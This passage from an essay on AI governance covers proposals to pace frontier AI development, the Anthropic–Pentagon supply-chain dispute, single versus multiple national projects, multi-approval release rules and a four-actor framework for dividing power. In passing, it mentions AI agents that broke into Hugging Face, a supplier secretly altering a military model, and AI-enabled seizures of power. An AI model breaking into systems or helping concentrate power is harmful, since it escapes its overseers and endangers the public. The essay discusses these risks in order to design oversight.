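Amodei's other two steps would limit how quickly AI improves. Developers in democratic countries would coordinate on the rate of progress, with a waiver from competition law, which normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Governments would then seek agreement with China at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes these steps and finds a serious difficulty in checking compliance, because nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving its successor, whereas missiles can be counted by satellite.

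Critics also object to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to go public. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel that would burden new companies and protect established ones.

A limit on progress can protect both the public and the leading companies, so Anthropic's benefit doesn't settle whether the limit is wise. But it does show why the leading companies shouldn't write the limit themselves. A legislature could set one that applied to all large developers and exempted small ones, and it could consult evaluators without giving developers a vote. Amodei accepts much of this. His September essay called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, and in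 November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

By early December, developers had made some progress on evaluators and agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, but they had not announced a common speed limit. Trump has called fear of AI a hoax. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's leadership dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

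### When a supplier refuses a government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the opposite question, whether a private company should restrain a state. The Defense Department began using Claude in 2025 under a policy that restricted some uses. That September, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

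In March 2026, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government had never publicly given an American company this label. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result.

The government's case rests on who commands the armed forces. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives. The Justice Department also said that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation. That worry has some force, because an AI supplier builds limits into the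 model and may change them in the next version.

Amodei replied that Anthropic accepts the military's right to make operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He argued that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), from the campaign organisation GPD, argues that good governance should let companies refuse unsafe uses or attach conditions. It also points out that a standard of "every lawful purpose" gives little protection where no comprehensive federal law defines which uses of AI are lawful.

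The courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its criticism, and struck down one designation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

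On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

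Openly refusing to sell something is a modest check on a government. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's restrictions and could turn to a competitor, so Anthropic could make certain uses slower or more expensive but couldn't forbid them. A company that secretly altered a model the army already relied on would be making a military decision itself, and the government would have good reason to stop it. The case is harder when a country has only one capable supplier. The supplier's refusal would then be a veto over public policy, but a government that forced it to comply would remove one of the last parties able to refuse.

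Congress could settle the dispute better than either side by writing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because a company's next chief executive can drop its terms of service.

### One project or several

Merging the United States' frontier developers into one national project would end the race among them, but the race with China would continue and might get worse. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control of AI would be, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. Under some conditions both pause, while under others both would like to pause but each fears that its rival will carry on. The larger the winner's advantage looks, the less room there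 is for an agreement, and a rival could easily see a huge national project as a sign that its owner expects to take everything.

Competition also affects spending on safety. Suppose an extra test delays a release by three months and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected saving for the developer (1% of $10 billion) | $100 million |
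| Expected saving for everybody (1% of $100 billion) | $1 billion |
| Cost of the delay if rivals release meanwhile | $300 million |
| Cost of the delay if nobody else releases | $50 million |

A developer that counts only its own gains and losses skips the test if its rivals are racing, because the delay would cost it $300 million and the test would save it only $100 million. A single project would run the test, since the delay would cost it only $50 million, but separate companies would run it too if a law made all of them wait. If the delay cost $200 million even without competitors, a single project that counted only its own gains and losses would skip the test, even though the test would save the world $1 billion. Merging companies removes the pressure from rivals but doesn't make anyone count the harm to outsiders. A public project might count harm to its own citizens and still overlook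 harm to foreigners.

A merged project would have fewer buildings and networks to guard against theft, and a state can pay for better protection than most companies can. But it would also gather every developer's best methods in one place, where a single spy could take them all. Whether merging reduces the risk of theft overall depends on how well the separate companies guard their models now and how many people the merged project would employ.

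The strongest objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power and make an AI-enabled seizure of power easier. Customers, evaluators and dissatisfied employees would have nowhere else to go. Even the Pentagon benefited from having several suppliers. An international project would be harder for one government to seize, because several governments would share control, but it would face the same problem of trust as a "CERN for AI".

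The case for merging competing efforts into a single project therefore assumes that competitors can't be made to follow common rules. If such rules were enforceable, several companies could achieve most of the safety benefit and still restrain one another. A single project might be less reckless than competitors without enforceable rules, but it would mean relying on whoever runs it.

### Releases that need several approvals

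A government could leave AI companies separate but stop them from acting alone. For example, a developer might need approval from three of five independent bodies before it released a frontier model or started a very large training run. The five might be a national testing institute, a foreign one, a nonprofit evaluator, an insurer and a citizens' panel. The protection from any such rule depends on the bodies making different mistakes.

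At least two of them would therefore need to run their own tests, with enough time and access, instead of relying on the company's results. A government that appointed three of the five members could also approve its favourite company's models and block a critic's.

The approvers' incentives could instead make them too cautious. An official who approves a harmful model may lose her job, while few people will blame her for delaying a useful one. Delay can also be dangerous, such as when a model has a serious security flaw and its developer needs to replace it within hours. The rules would need a fast route for repairs, but developers would then be tempted to describe new versions as repairs.

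A threshold for large training runs has similar problems, because a developer could split one run into several smaller ones or make an approved model far more capable through later reinforcement learning. A rule about releases would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released them. Approvals would therefore have to cover risky use inside the company, where outsiders currently see the least.

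A narrower version looks easier to start with. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work and tell other developers, who would pause related work. The developers would study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or law.

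OpenAI's September pause partly followed this pattern, but OpenAI alone would decide when to resume. A law could require two outside bodies to agree before a company restarts work after a serious incident. Those bodies would investigate a specific failure rather than have to predict every danger in advance. Companies might respond by hiding incidents or giving them milder names, so the law would also have to protect employees who report them. It would not prevent an irreversible first incident.

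### Dividing power among four kinds of actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that lawmakers keep treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, although some systems now screen job applicants, decide loans and shape what people read with little human involvement. They propose a broader change, which is to treat such systems as a fourth actor in society, the "gorilla" of the title, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do and don't attribute personhood or consciousness to them.

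Each of the four actors can hold economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they believe), authoritative and physical power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use this framework to look for where AI has upset an earlier balance. For example, a bank that uses software to decide loans gains economic power over applicants, who lose the chance to argue with a loan officer. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues draw on federalism and the separation of powers to propose a polycentric arrangement, in which the four actors check one another.

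The map helps with cases that a list of regulators would miss. For example, an AI system could weaken a parliament without breaking any rule if most citizens came to rely on it for political information. Safety tests before release might not detect this effect, because it depends on how many people use the system.

An actor can check another only if it has some independence from it. Companies train today's AI systems, own them and can change them overnight, so a system can check its developer only as long as the developer allows it. Madison's warning about officials who depend on another branch for their pay applies even more strongly to software. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic chose the restrictions built into Claude, and the court treated them as the company's decisions.

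Calling AI a separate actor could also help companies avoid blame. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the system decided, although the bank chose the system and profits from it. Any law built on the four-actor idea would need to keep a named person or company liable for each system. If AI systems did become independent of their developers, blaming the system might be fair, but a court can't fine or imprison a model.

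People are the weakest of the four in practice. They can vote, sue, strike or stop using a product, but they act slowly and mostly in large numbers, while a company can change a system that reaches hundreds of millions of users in an afternoon. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their analysis to liberal democracies with market economies, because the checks they describe require a state that already distributes power. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover China, whose companies build some of the most capable models outside the United States.
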